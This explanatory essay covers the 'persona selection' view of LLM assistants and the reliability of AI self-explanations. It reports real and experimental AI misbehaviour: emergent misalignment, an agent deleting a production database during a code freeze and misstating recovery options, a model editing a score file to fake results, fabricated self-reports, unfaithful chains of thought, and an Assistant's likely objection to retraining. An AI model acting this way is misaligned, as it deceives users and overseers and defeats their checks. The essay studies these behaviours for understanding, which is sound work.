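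A base model can play an assistant without further training if its context sets up that role. In 2021, researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's question, and the base model continued in the same way. It was still predicting text, but the samples had made a helpful reply the most probable continuation.

Post-training then refines the personality of one such character, the Assistant, and makes it the default speaker. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this kind of training is the core method for shaping the personalities of the leading models. In this theory, the model can also learn new skills at this stage, such as the format for tool commands, but it learns them as things the Assistant can do.

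### Beliefs for the character, not for the program

The story about Linda and David shows why Marks and colleagues separate the LLM from the Assistant. Linda wants David's help and David wants her to fail, and the same weights produce both characters. A reader can predict what each character will do next by attributing these aims to them, but would be wrong to attribute either aim to the LLM.

The Assistant is easier to predict than most characters because the model plays it repeatedly. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes an older view on which the model is a simulator and every character is temporary. On the newer view, post-training privileges the Assistant, giving it stable values and traits that appear without any special prompt. Someone who knows that Claude's Assistant dislikes answering harmful questions can therefore guess that it will also object to retraining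 that would make it answer them.

This approach works better when the character is coherent. The forum essay *llms roleplay characters* calls the Assistant weird and argues that the major companies other than Anthropic put essentially no effort into making it consistent. Developers want it to be truthful and cheerful, and some may also want it to deny having feelings, which are hard traits to combine in one believable character.

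We can talk about the Assistant's beliefs in this way, as we do about Holmes's, without claiming that it is conscious. Unlike Holmes, though, the Assistant can affect the real world, because software can carry out the commands it writes, such as a command to delete a folder.

### Lessons from insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues retrained chat models on examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code. The retrained models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic replies to questions unrelated to programming. Some replies expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the experiment, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not arise when the training data contained secure code, or insecure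 code presented as educational.

Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code in reply to an innocent request. Suppose the model assigns a probability to each of three candidate characters for the Assistant. Each example of insecure code multiplies a character's probability by the chance that this character would have written it, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 100%. The numbers below are invented.

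| Character | Share before | Chance of adding a flaw nobody asked for | Share after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 97% | 0.001 | 14% |
| Careless programmer | 2% | 0.05 | 14% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 0.5 | 72% |

The malicious programmer also says malicious things about other subjects, so the change spreads beyond code. But if the user asks for the flaw, perhaps because she teaches a security course, all three characters would supply it, so their shares stay the same. This fits a later finding that the same insecure code no longer makes a model broadly malicious if the training prompts request it. Researchers call adding such requests inoculation prompting.

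This view also fits other odd results. After researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it began answering as if it lived in the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States had 38 states. Another model learned from many written statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although this training included no examples of it doing so.

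A sceptic could object, with some justification, that researchers had published these results before Marks and colleagues explained them, and that the explanation is flexible. If careless programmers add such flaws half the time instead of one time in twenty, the careless character ends up with 63% and the malicious one with 31%, so the theory mainly predicts a sloppy assistant. The malicious share still rises from 1% to 31%, so the theory predicts the direction of the change with either set of numbers. But it can't predict the size without measurements of these shares, which Marks and colleagues don't provide.

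Predictions made in advance would be better evidence, and the theory makes some. Suppose developers want a model to keep its instructions secret. Training it to reply "I don't know" should make it more willing to lie about other things than training it to reply "I can't say", which should not have this effect, because an honest character who knew the instructions could say only the second.

### Persona vectors

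If the Assistant is one character among many, the network should represent it much as it represents the others. For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues found that traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate correspond to directions in the space of these activations, which they called persona vectors. Researchers can find a persona vector by taking a model's average activations when it shows the trait and subtracting the average when it doesn't. Adding the vector to a model's activations produces the trait. Prompts and training data that encourage the trait shift the activations in the same direction.

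*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found these directions in the open model OLMo-3 within the first 0.22% of its pretraining, and they remained largely effective for steering the finished chat model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models encode emotions as clearly as their post-trained versions do. Both results suggest that the Assistant's ingredients come from pretraining, but they don't show that post-training combines them into a single character.

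The insecure-code results provide a more direct link. According to Marks and colleagues, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o. Turning the feature up made the model more misaligned, and turning it down made it less so. The feature was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

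Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues in Bonn have since found something similar in four open models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature was enough to produce misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had behaved well. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

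Vetter and colleagues also found that the harmful training weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. This gives some support to a simpler explanation, that narrow retraining just weakens the safety training. Both may happen at once, but weakened safety training alone would not explain why strengthening a villain-like feature makes a well-behaved model misbehave.

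Marks and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias in all this evidence. Features that a model inherits from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than those it develops later. Researchers would then find the inherited ones more often, even if the others mattered just as much.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the Assistant among the other characters. Several of them work at Anthropic, including Jack Lindsey, who also co-wrote the persona selection post, but they studied three open models from other companies (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

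The researchers gave each model 275 roles, such as "consultant", "jester" and "ghost", with five different prompts for each role. In every role, the model answered 240 questions like "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" The researchers then averaged the model's activations over the answers that fitted the role, which gave each role a position in the space of possible activations. They did the same for the model's default behaviour.

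The main direction of variation was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, near the default Assistant, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activations minus the average for all the roles. When they pushed a model away from the Assistant's end, it became more likely to stop identifying as an AI. For example, when Qwen was pushed this way and told to act as an economist, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo.

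The axis also affects which characters base models describe. The researchers took it from the post-trained versions of two models and used it to steer the base versions as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant's end made the completions describe therapists and consultants more often, and people with a religious purpose less often. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters and later added other associations, such as being an AI.

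### Drift in emotional conversations

Lu and colleagues tested whether models stay in character by having other LLMs play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and tracked the model's position along the axis. The model stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away when simulated users discussed emotional problems as they might with a therapist, or pressed it about its own nature. This happened with all three models, whichever LLM played the user.

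In one conversation, Llama drifted so far from the Assistant that it encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Models close to the Assistant very rarely gave harmful replies, but distance from it doesn't always lead to harm. The "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far away, and only "demon" sharply raises the rate of harmful replies.

Much of the drift is a response to the user's latest message rather than a gradual build-up over many turns. The content of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position on its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A request for a checklist tends to bring the Assistant back, while a painful confession tends to move the model away, wherever it was before. Earlier turns still matter indirectly, because people rarely make a painful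 confession without some conversation leading up to it.

The researchers could also hold a model in place with a method they call activation capping. If h is the list of activations, v the direction of the axis (scaled to length one), p the model's position along it and τ the lowest position allowed, the software replaces h with

h − v × min(p − τ, 0).

If τ is 5 and the model is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the model has fallen to 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2v, which brings the position back to 5. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% when the model had been prompted to play a harmful character. It did not lower scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour as well as describing it. But the models are older and smaller than the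 leading products, and simulated users may not behave like people in distress.

### Mistakes no character would make

Chat assistants sometimes behave in ways that don't resemble human behavior. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its chain of thought but began its answer with "No". It then said the sum was incorrect, said it was actually correct, and apologized for the confusion. LLMs good at advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

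Marks and colleagues compare such errors to a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. Either way, the author is still writing a character. The error would count against the theory only if the author had some other purpose, such as hiding a coded message in the numbers. Marks and colleagues think the system miscounts letters because the LLM lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, and that the gibberish exploits bugs in the LLM, much as alcohol would impair the author.

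Ignorance can't explain the wrong answer about the sum, because the chain of thought got the sum right. One suggested explanation is that the LLM has learned two incompatible things about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it tends to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. The LLM may then play the Assistant inconsistently, as an actor might when given contradictory stage directions.

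These explanations are plausible, but together they make the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it and inhuman behaviour is put down to the author's limited skill. Researchers could test some of the explanations by checking whether the same LLM makes the mistake when it isn't writing as the Assistant. If it always gets the sum right in a story about a schoolteacher, the problem lies in how it portrays the Assistant.

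### The coin flip

A stranger result comes from a text that Marks and colleagues wrote in the voice of a user who flips a coin to decide which of two tasks to offer. If it lands heads, the task is to work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, which is one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite tasks. If it lands tails, the task is to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply, which is one of its least favourite. The text ends just before the user reveals how the coin landed, and the LLM has to continue it.

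A pure predictor of what users write should give heads and tails about equal probability when a user reports a coin flip. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model usually gave each result about 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias was systematic across 50 versions of the test, which used five preferred and five dispreferred tasks and swapped which one went with heads.

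The Assistant wasn't speaking, yet its preferences seem to have influenced the outcome, so post-training must have changed more than the Assistant's own lines. But the result may not show a preference in any rich sense. Even outside a chat, post-trained models are extremely reluctant to continue certain dangerous texts, such as instructions for making anthrax. If the dispreferred tasks were mostly harmful, like the one involving the water supply, a general tendency to avoid harmful text might produce the same bias. Testing harmless tasks that Claude dislikes would help separate the two explanations.

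### Is there anything behind the character?

The coin flip matters because a safety team that understood the Assistant perfectly might still miss something in the LLM. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this.

| View | What the LLM adds to its characters | Is understanding the Assistant enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | Aims of its own, possibly alien ones | No |
| Router | A simple mechanism for choosing which character to play | Not always |
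| Operating system | No aims, only the means of running a character | Yes, apart from errors |

A popular drawing shows the LLM as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a mask that represents the friendly Assistant. On this view, the LLM plays the Assistant for reasons of its own and could one day stop. On the operating-system view, the LLM does not use the Assistant for its own ends, just as the laws of physics do not use people.

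An example in the post illustrates the router view. Suppose an LLM can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the Olympics. Bob doesn't know who won, so no character is lying, but the user still gets a misleading answer. A test for signs of a dishonest character might find none.

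The coin flip is consistent with each view. A defender of the shoggoth view would take it as a sign that the LLM itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. A defender of the operating system view could reply that the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other text the LLM writes. Another view is that the LLM has learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like.

The behavior of post-trained models outside a chat is some evidence against the strongest shoggoth view. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual formatting, it treated them as part of a computer file and continued the file, showing no sign of pursuing a goal. But a system with hidden aims might have no reason to reveal them there, so one such example is weak evidence. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the question.

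### What heavier training might change

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, can produce skilled behaviour with no character behind it. Programs that started from random weights have learned to play superhuman chess and Go from rewards alone, without seeing any human games. Such a program must have learned to pursue victory from scratch. As developers use more reinforcement learning to train LLMs, the Assistant character might explain less of what the finished systems do.

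There are reasons to expect the character to survive. An LLM can already produce purposeful behaviour flexibly by writing as people who want things, and adapting this ability is probably easier than developing a new one. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. They also cite a study in which LLMs struggled to learn unfamiliar codes. But another study found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities.

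*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out that the theory implies a base model should already contain all the ingredients of the finished persona. Studies comparing models before and after post-training have found some features that exist only afterwards, though in one study these were less than 1% of all features. Many of the new features relate to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. They could be additions to the Assistant or the beginnings of something else.

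From their daily work, the Anthropic researchers had the impression that the theory predicted behaviour no worse after 2025, a year in which post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this. An independent study of a related question is less reassuring. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability various LLMs gave to each person's actual responses. Base models nearly always predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions did. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

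These effects are small, and they don't contradict the persona selection model. An Assistant who resembles an expert consultant would make fewer of the mistakes that ordinary participants make, and so would be worse at predicting what those participants do. But the results do count against treating "human-like" as a single quality, because an assistant can express frustration like a person and still poorly predict what a person would do.

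Heavier training could also leave the Assistant in control of the system's behavior but change it until it no longer resembled anyone in the pretraining text. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with this, but it could equally come from an ordinary character who cuts corners or from a habit that belongs to no character.

### Stories with no AI in them

The most pointed challenge from outside Anthropic came in September 2026 with *Story Imprinting*. Researchers working with the group Truthful AI retrained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another, none of which contained an AI. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful.

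The retrained Assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary chats where a simulated user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A version retrained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of chats with rude users. The Assistant had learned this behavior from human characters but still described itself as an AI.

The Assistant also copied some characters more than others. In a test with another model, Kimi-K2.6, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training, the Assistant copied the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of chats and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. Swapping the bees and crows did not remove the difference. In another test, on GPT-4.1, the helpful characters differed only in whether objects in the story linked them to a famous university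 such as Yale or to a less prestigious one. The Assistant copied the first group's habit in 49.6% of chats and the second group's in 21.7%.

Part of this fits Marks and colleagues' account very well, since the Assistant is evidently close to helpful human characters, as the axis study had found. But their explanation of insecure code depended on what a reply reveals about the person who wrote it, and writing a story about a treacherous helper is hardly evidence of treachery, because anyone can write one. The model also did not select a ready-made character from its pretraining, since people who mention bees whenever they hear "don't" are rare in written text.

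*Story Imprinting* suggests instead that the LLM learns what tends to follow a certain internal state, such as the state of writing as a helpful character who has just heard "don't". A chat puts the LLM in a similar enough state for the habit to carry over. On this account, the Assistant still shares its machinery with other characters, but training doesn't mainly work by revealing who the Assistant is. The stories were artificial and the training concentrated, and the effect was much weaker when the researchers trained a base model on the stories mixed with more ordinary text. It is therefore unclear how much real novels affect real products.

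### Talking to a character

Under the character model, a user would expect the reply to depend on what sort of conversation the text seems to be. The most dramatic examples come from people who deliberately change the character. When Lu and colleagues told their three models to play someone likely to help with a harmful request, the models gave harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time. Without the role, they gave harmful replies to the same requests at most 4.5% of the time.

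On everyday questions, giving an LLM a new role changes its decisions much less than people might hope. *ANIMASK* (2026) placed LLM-played characters in simulated stories and compared their decisions with those of the same LLM without the persona. The decisions differed at only about a quarter of the decision points. The persona made an effective difference at 7% of them with Gemini and 18% with DeepSeek. A character could describe its personality accurately in an interview and still do what the LLM would have done without the persona.

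*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in advice. A sceptical character and a warm one, built on the same model, differed sharply in tone and humour but gave similar main recommendations. The sceptic added some contingency plans, and the persona also affected how complete the factual answers were. Someone with a business plan can ask for a sceptical investor's view to get more objections. But if the sceptic and a kindly mentor both like the plan, she shouldn't count them as two separate opinions.

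She also shouldn't treat a persona as a stand-in for a particular customer. When Binz and colleagues gave their models details about each participant, such as age, gender, nationality and education, predictions of what that person did barely improved. The model may write a convincing 35-year-old teacher without accurately predicting what a real teacher of that age would buy.

Long conversations need more care when they become personal. Suppose a man spends an evening telling a chatbot about his divorce, then asks whether he can take a second sleeping pill. The earlier conversation is still in the context window, so the model may be playing a somewhat different character from the Assistant that usually answers medical questions. A short factual question should partly restore the usual character, because the latest message has the most influence. He would do better to ask in a new chat, giving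 the name of the pill, the dose and anything else he has taken, and better still to ask a pharmacist.

A new chat removes the drift, but it doesn't provide a second opinion as another pharmacist would, because the reply comes from the same weights and the same default character. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of a user's questions and a 30% chance on the other half, and she can't tell which half a question belongs to. A single answer is wrong 40% of the time. If two chats were independent, the second would be wrong in 40% of the cases where the first was. But a wrong first answer makes it more likely that the question is from the harder half, so the second is wrong in about 63% of those cases. If the answers differ, she knows that at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, she has reason to check a source that doesn't depend on the same model.

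## Asking the system to explain itself

When two chats give different answers, many people ask the chatbot why it changed its mind. They ask similar questions when an agent deletes a file or a reply is obviously wrong. The system nearly always gives a reason, and each mental model implies something different about how reliable that reason is.

| Mental model | What the reply to "Why did you do that?" should be | What the user should do with it |
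|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A true report of the cause | Believe it |
| Tool | Nothing of value, because only the logs record what happened | Read the logs |
| Agent or colleague | A confession or an excuse, depending on its aims | Look for a motive |
| Character | Whatever such a character would say at that point | Treat it as a plausible story and check it |

When a user asks a model to explain an earlier answer, the model continues the text as it would after any other message. Its explanation may draw on whatever produced that answer, but it doesn't have to.

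### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit's coding agent. On 18 July he posted that it had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the program. SFist (2025) describes screenshots he shared, in which the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked" and disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes first. According to Tom's Hardware, when Lemkin asked the agent to score its own behaviour, it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe.

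In posts that LatestLY reprints, Lemkin also wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. He then reported that the rollback worked. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data manually and thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the live production database, and called this unacceptable. According to NDTV, he also mentioned backups that users can restore with one click, and promised a refund and an investigation. Lemkin and Masad therefore agree about the deletion. The evidence for the false statement about the rollback is Lemkin's account, which is consistent with Masad's remark about backups. The evidence that the agent panicked is its own text.

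The oracle model would have misled users here, because anyone who believed the agent would have given up on data that could be restored. The agent's statement about the rollback exaggerated the damage, whereas an agent making excuses should play it down. LatestLY still called the statement a lie, which is how it looks to someone who thinks of the system as an agent with something to hide.

The character model explains the wording better. A programmer who had just wrecked a live database and faced a furious client might well write that he had panicked and that everything was lost. The character model explains the mistake about the rollback less well, since a contrite programmer could also have known the right answer. AI models tend to guess when they lack a fact, which the usual tests reward, and this tendency explains the mistake at least as well.

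Lemkin called Replit "a tool, with flaws like every tool", in a post quoted by The Stack. Applying the tool model would have meant checking the documentation. According to a description quoted by The Stack, apparently Replit's own, the rollback covers "any database changes". The description also refers to the user's development environment, so a careful reader could still have wondered whether the rollback covered live data, which was settled by trying it.

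### The laptop and the blazer

Some self-reports describe things that cannot have happened. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Its explanations for errors included physical mishaps with this computer, such as miscopying a number because it had wrapped onto a second line of the screen.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a longer episode. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from the firm Andon Labs. On 31 March 2025, it referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red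 tie.

Employees pointed out that an LLM cannot wear clothes. The system then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a fictitious meeting with that team, at which it supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. The system gave this explanation to the employees and went back to running the shop.

Marks and colleagues attribute the claims about the laptop and the blazer to the human characters that an LLM draws on when it writes as the Assistant. People who get a number wrong have often misread a screen, and shopkeepers do deliver things. This explanation seems more likely than deliberate deception, because neither claim had any obvious benefit. But these are anecdotes that people remembered because they were strange, and Anthropic writes that it does not understand what set off the blazer episode.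 The setup had also misled the system, for instance by telling it that it was using email when its messages went through the office chat service Slack.

The invented meeting matters more than the blazer to someone asking a system why it behaved as it did, because the system gave the meeting as its explanation. That explanation accounted for everything the employees had seen, and the strange behaviour stopped afterwards, but it was as false as the claims it explained.

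### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A system's explanation of itself can sound plausible and still be wrong. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers without writing out the steps. They broke the model's activations into interpretable patterns, called features, and mapped how these influenced each other and the answer.

Researchers found two processes running side by side when the model added 36 and 59. One added rough values to get about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, which means the sum must end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

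When someone asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is a correct way to add, but it isn't how the model had computed the answer. The model probably learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned the explanation from the many people in its training text who describe carrying the one, while its own method developed because it helped to predict digits.

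Networks of this type can learn a more orderly method. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained one to add whole numbers and verified its entire procedure, including rare cases. Anyone who wants to know how that network adds can read the analysis instead of asking the network. For commercial models, researchers have only partial traces of selected examples, so the addition result shows that a model can misdescribe its method but not how often it does.

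### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought should be better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use what it has written to reach the answer. The same Anthropic researchers found that the model sometimes does use it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the computation the researchers traced.

The researchers also asked for a calculation involving cos(23423), which the model cannot work out without a calculator. It wrote that it had used one, although it had none, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation. In another version, the problem was 5 × cos(23423), and the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards from 4, dividing by 5 to get 0.8. It gave 0.8 as the cosine, then multiplied by 5 as if calculating the answer for the first time. (The true cosine,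 in radians, is about 0.755.) When the researchers changed the number the user suggested, the model's working changed to match.

These examples were artificial, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. A separate Anthropic study in 2025 measured how often reasoning models leave out what influenced them. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so an honest explanation would mention the hint. In these cases, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's 39%.

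An admission is therefore much more informative than silence. Suppose a hint has influenced half of a model's answers. The model mentions the hint in 25% of those cases, and in 1% of the cases where the hint made no difference (the half and the 1% are invented). If it mentions the hint, the chance that the hint mattered is

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.01) = 96%.

If it does not, the chance is

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.99) = 43%,

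which is barely lower than the 50% we started with. A user who reads through the reasoning, finds nothing suspicious and relaxes has learned very little.

The study is limited because both models are old and because a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. When a problem is too long for the model to solve without written steps, more of the work has to appear in the text, so the chain of thought should be more revealing.

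### Can a model detect its own states?

None of this rules out accurate self-reports. To test whether a model can make them, researchers need to know its internal states without relying on what it writes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) did this by adding the states himself. He made a vector for text in capital letters, using the same kind of subtraction that produces persona vectors, and added it to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

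In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought, which seemed related to loudness or shouting. It wrote this before the injection had affected any of its visible text, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own output. Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it meets this condition, is accurate, and depends on the state it describes. A model that correctly calls itself a neural network may not meet the last requirement, because it may only be repeating what it learned in training.

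Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models he tested, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and only when he injected it at a suitable layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, the production models never reported an injected thought, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. As with the hints, a model's "yes" is much stronger evidence than its "no".

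Even correct "yes" answers included unverified details. Opus 4.1 described the thought about shouting as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that such embellishments may be invented. Similarly, in replications, large open models often detected that something was unusual but could not identify it, and then guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues including Lindsey, again found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. The ability was strongest when the model was writing as an assistant, which suggests that post-training brings much of it out.

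Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closest to asking "Did you mean to do that?" He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply as though Claude had written it. When asked about the word on the next turn, Claude said it was an accident. When he repeated the test but also injected a vector for "bread" into Claude's activations from just before the word, Claude accepted the word as intentional.

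The model was evidently using its earlier internal states as well as the transcript. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that a model can retrieve what it computed at any earlier point in the text. A user who asks "why?" in the same conversation may therefore get an answer with some connection to the original computation. Most of that connection is lost if she pastes the reply into a new chat, or if the product has replaced the early part of the conversation with a summary. The experiment also shows that the model can be wrong about its own intentions, since it claimed as its own a word that Lindsey had written.

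### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) offers a possible explanation for why a model can report an injected thought but not how it adds numbers. It reports that Claude can put only a small part of its internal activity into words.

Their method estimates how much a given pattern of activations raises the probability of each token, now or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts, to pick out what the model is generally ready to say from what it happens to be saying. If h is the list of activations at some layer, J the table of average effects and W the model's final step from activations to token scores, then

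lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens, and the set of activation patterns it picks out the J-space.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered "Soccer", the "Soccer" pattern ranked high in its activations. To check that the pattern caused the answer, the researchers swapped the strengths of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" patterns and changed nothing else. Claude then reported that it had been thinking of rugby.

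This is a little circular, since the lens is designed to find patterns that affect what the model writes. In a more demanding test, the researchers checked whether activity outside the J-space could drive a report equally well. They split Claude's full representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. They then repeated the swap with each part at equal strength, and counted it as a success when the new item was among the model's five most probable answers.

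| What the researchers exchanged | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The lens patterns themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside it | 5% |

When they also stopped the outside part from affecting the J-space indirectly, the 5% fell to zero. So Claude's reports seem to depend on a small fraction of what it represents.

A system's explanation of itself can leave out processes that produce its output. In one test, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo, instead of García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so the process that wrote the Spanish did not use the information Claude reported.

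Adding 36 and 59 may similarly be a well-practised skill that runs without passing through the J-space. But intermediate results can appear there. When Claude silently worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared, then "seven". So it may be reasonable to trust a model's report of an intermediate value slightly more than its explanation of how it reached that value.

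The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it probably captures the J-space incompletely. Most experiments used Anthropic's own models. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

A model that can report something also may not report it honestly. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a test in which the model had to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the score file instead. As it typed the false numbers, "manipulation" appeared in its J-space, so the information needed for an accurate admission was there, whatever the model wrote.

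These results also make the Replit agent's "I panicked" harder to dismiss. Gurnee and colleagues saw "panic" appear in the J-space during some safety tests, and Marks and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro's decisions seemed to get worse when it expressed panic while playing Pokémon. Something similar may have happened inside Replit's agent, but only readings of its activations during the deletion could show that. "I panicked" would have been a likely reply to an angry customer whether or not it happened.

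### Which reports to believe and what to check

How much weight to give a self-report depends on what it is about. The table applies the findings to the kinds of self-report a user is likely to see.

| Self-report | Weight | What to consult |
|---|---|---|
| "I was thinking of rugby" | Some, in the same conversation | Repeated runs |
| "I went along with your suggestion" | Some, though its absence means little | The same question without the suggestion |
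| "I carried the one" | Almost none | The result, checked separately |
| "I ran the tests and they passed" | None by itself | The log |
| "The data can't be restored" | None by itself | The documentation, or the company |
| "I panicked" | Almost none as a cause | The instructions and commands before the event |
| "I used my laptop" | None | The list of tools the product gives the model |

A log is useful because the program that runs the agent loop writes it, while the model writes the summary for the user. Both may appear in the same window and look much alike. The shop owner whose agent reports that all eight tests passed should look for the program's log entry for the test run, and if there is none, she should run the tests herself.

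Logs cannot show why a model preferred one option to another, but a user can test possible reasons by changing one thing at a time, roughly as the hint researchers did. Suppose the shop owner asks which of two suppliers to use, and the assistant recommends Northgate, saying it is cheaper. She repeats the question in ten new chats with the suppliers in the original order and ten with the order reversed. If Northgate wins nine times when listed first and twice when listed second (invented figures), its position matters more than the assistant's explanation suggests. She can then raise the price she lists for Northgate and see whether the recommendation changes. She uses new chats because an explanation already in the context may influence the next answer.

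A system's explanation can still help a user decide what to test. The Replit agent's explanation mentioned an instruction to show changes before making them, so Lemkin could check whether that instruction was in the agent's context and whether any software enforced it. Replit responded by automatically separating the development database from the live one, which protects customers' data even if an agent ignores its instructions.

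## Experiments on how descriptions of AI change users

Someone who calls her coding agent a tool may be more likely to read its logs than someone who calls it a colleague, but the word may not be the reason. Caution might lead her both to prefer "tool" and to read the logs, in which case she would keep reading them even if a friend persuaded her to say "colleague". A survey can show that a mental model and a habit go together, but to find out whether the model causes the habit, researchers have to change the mental models of some people, chosen at random, and see whether their behaviour changes too.

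*LLMs as Oracles* varied whether people thought they were talking to an AI, but only recorded the metaphors they already had. Other researchers have varied the description of the system itself.

### What people compare AI to

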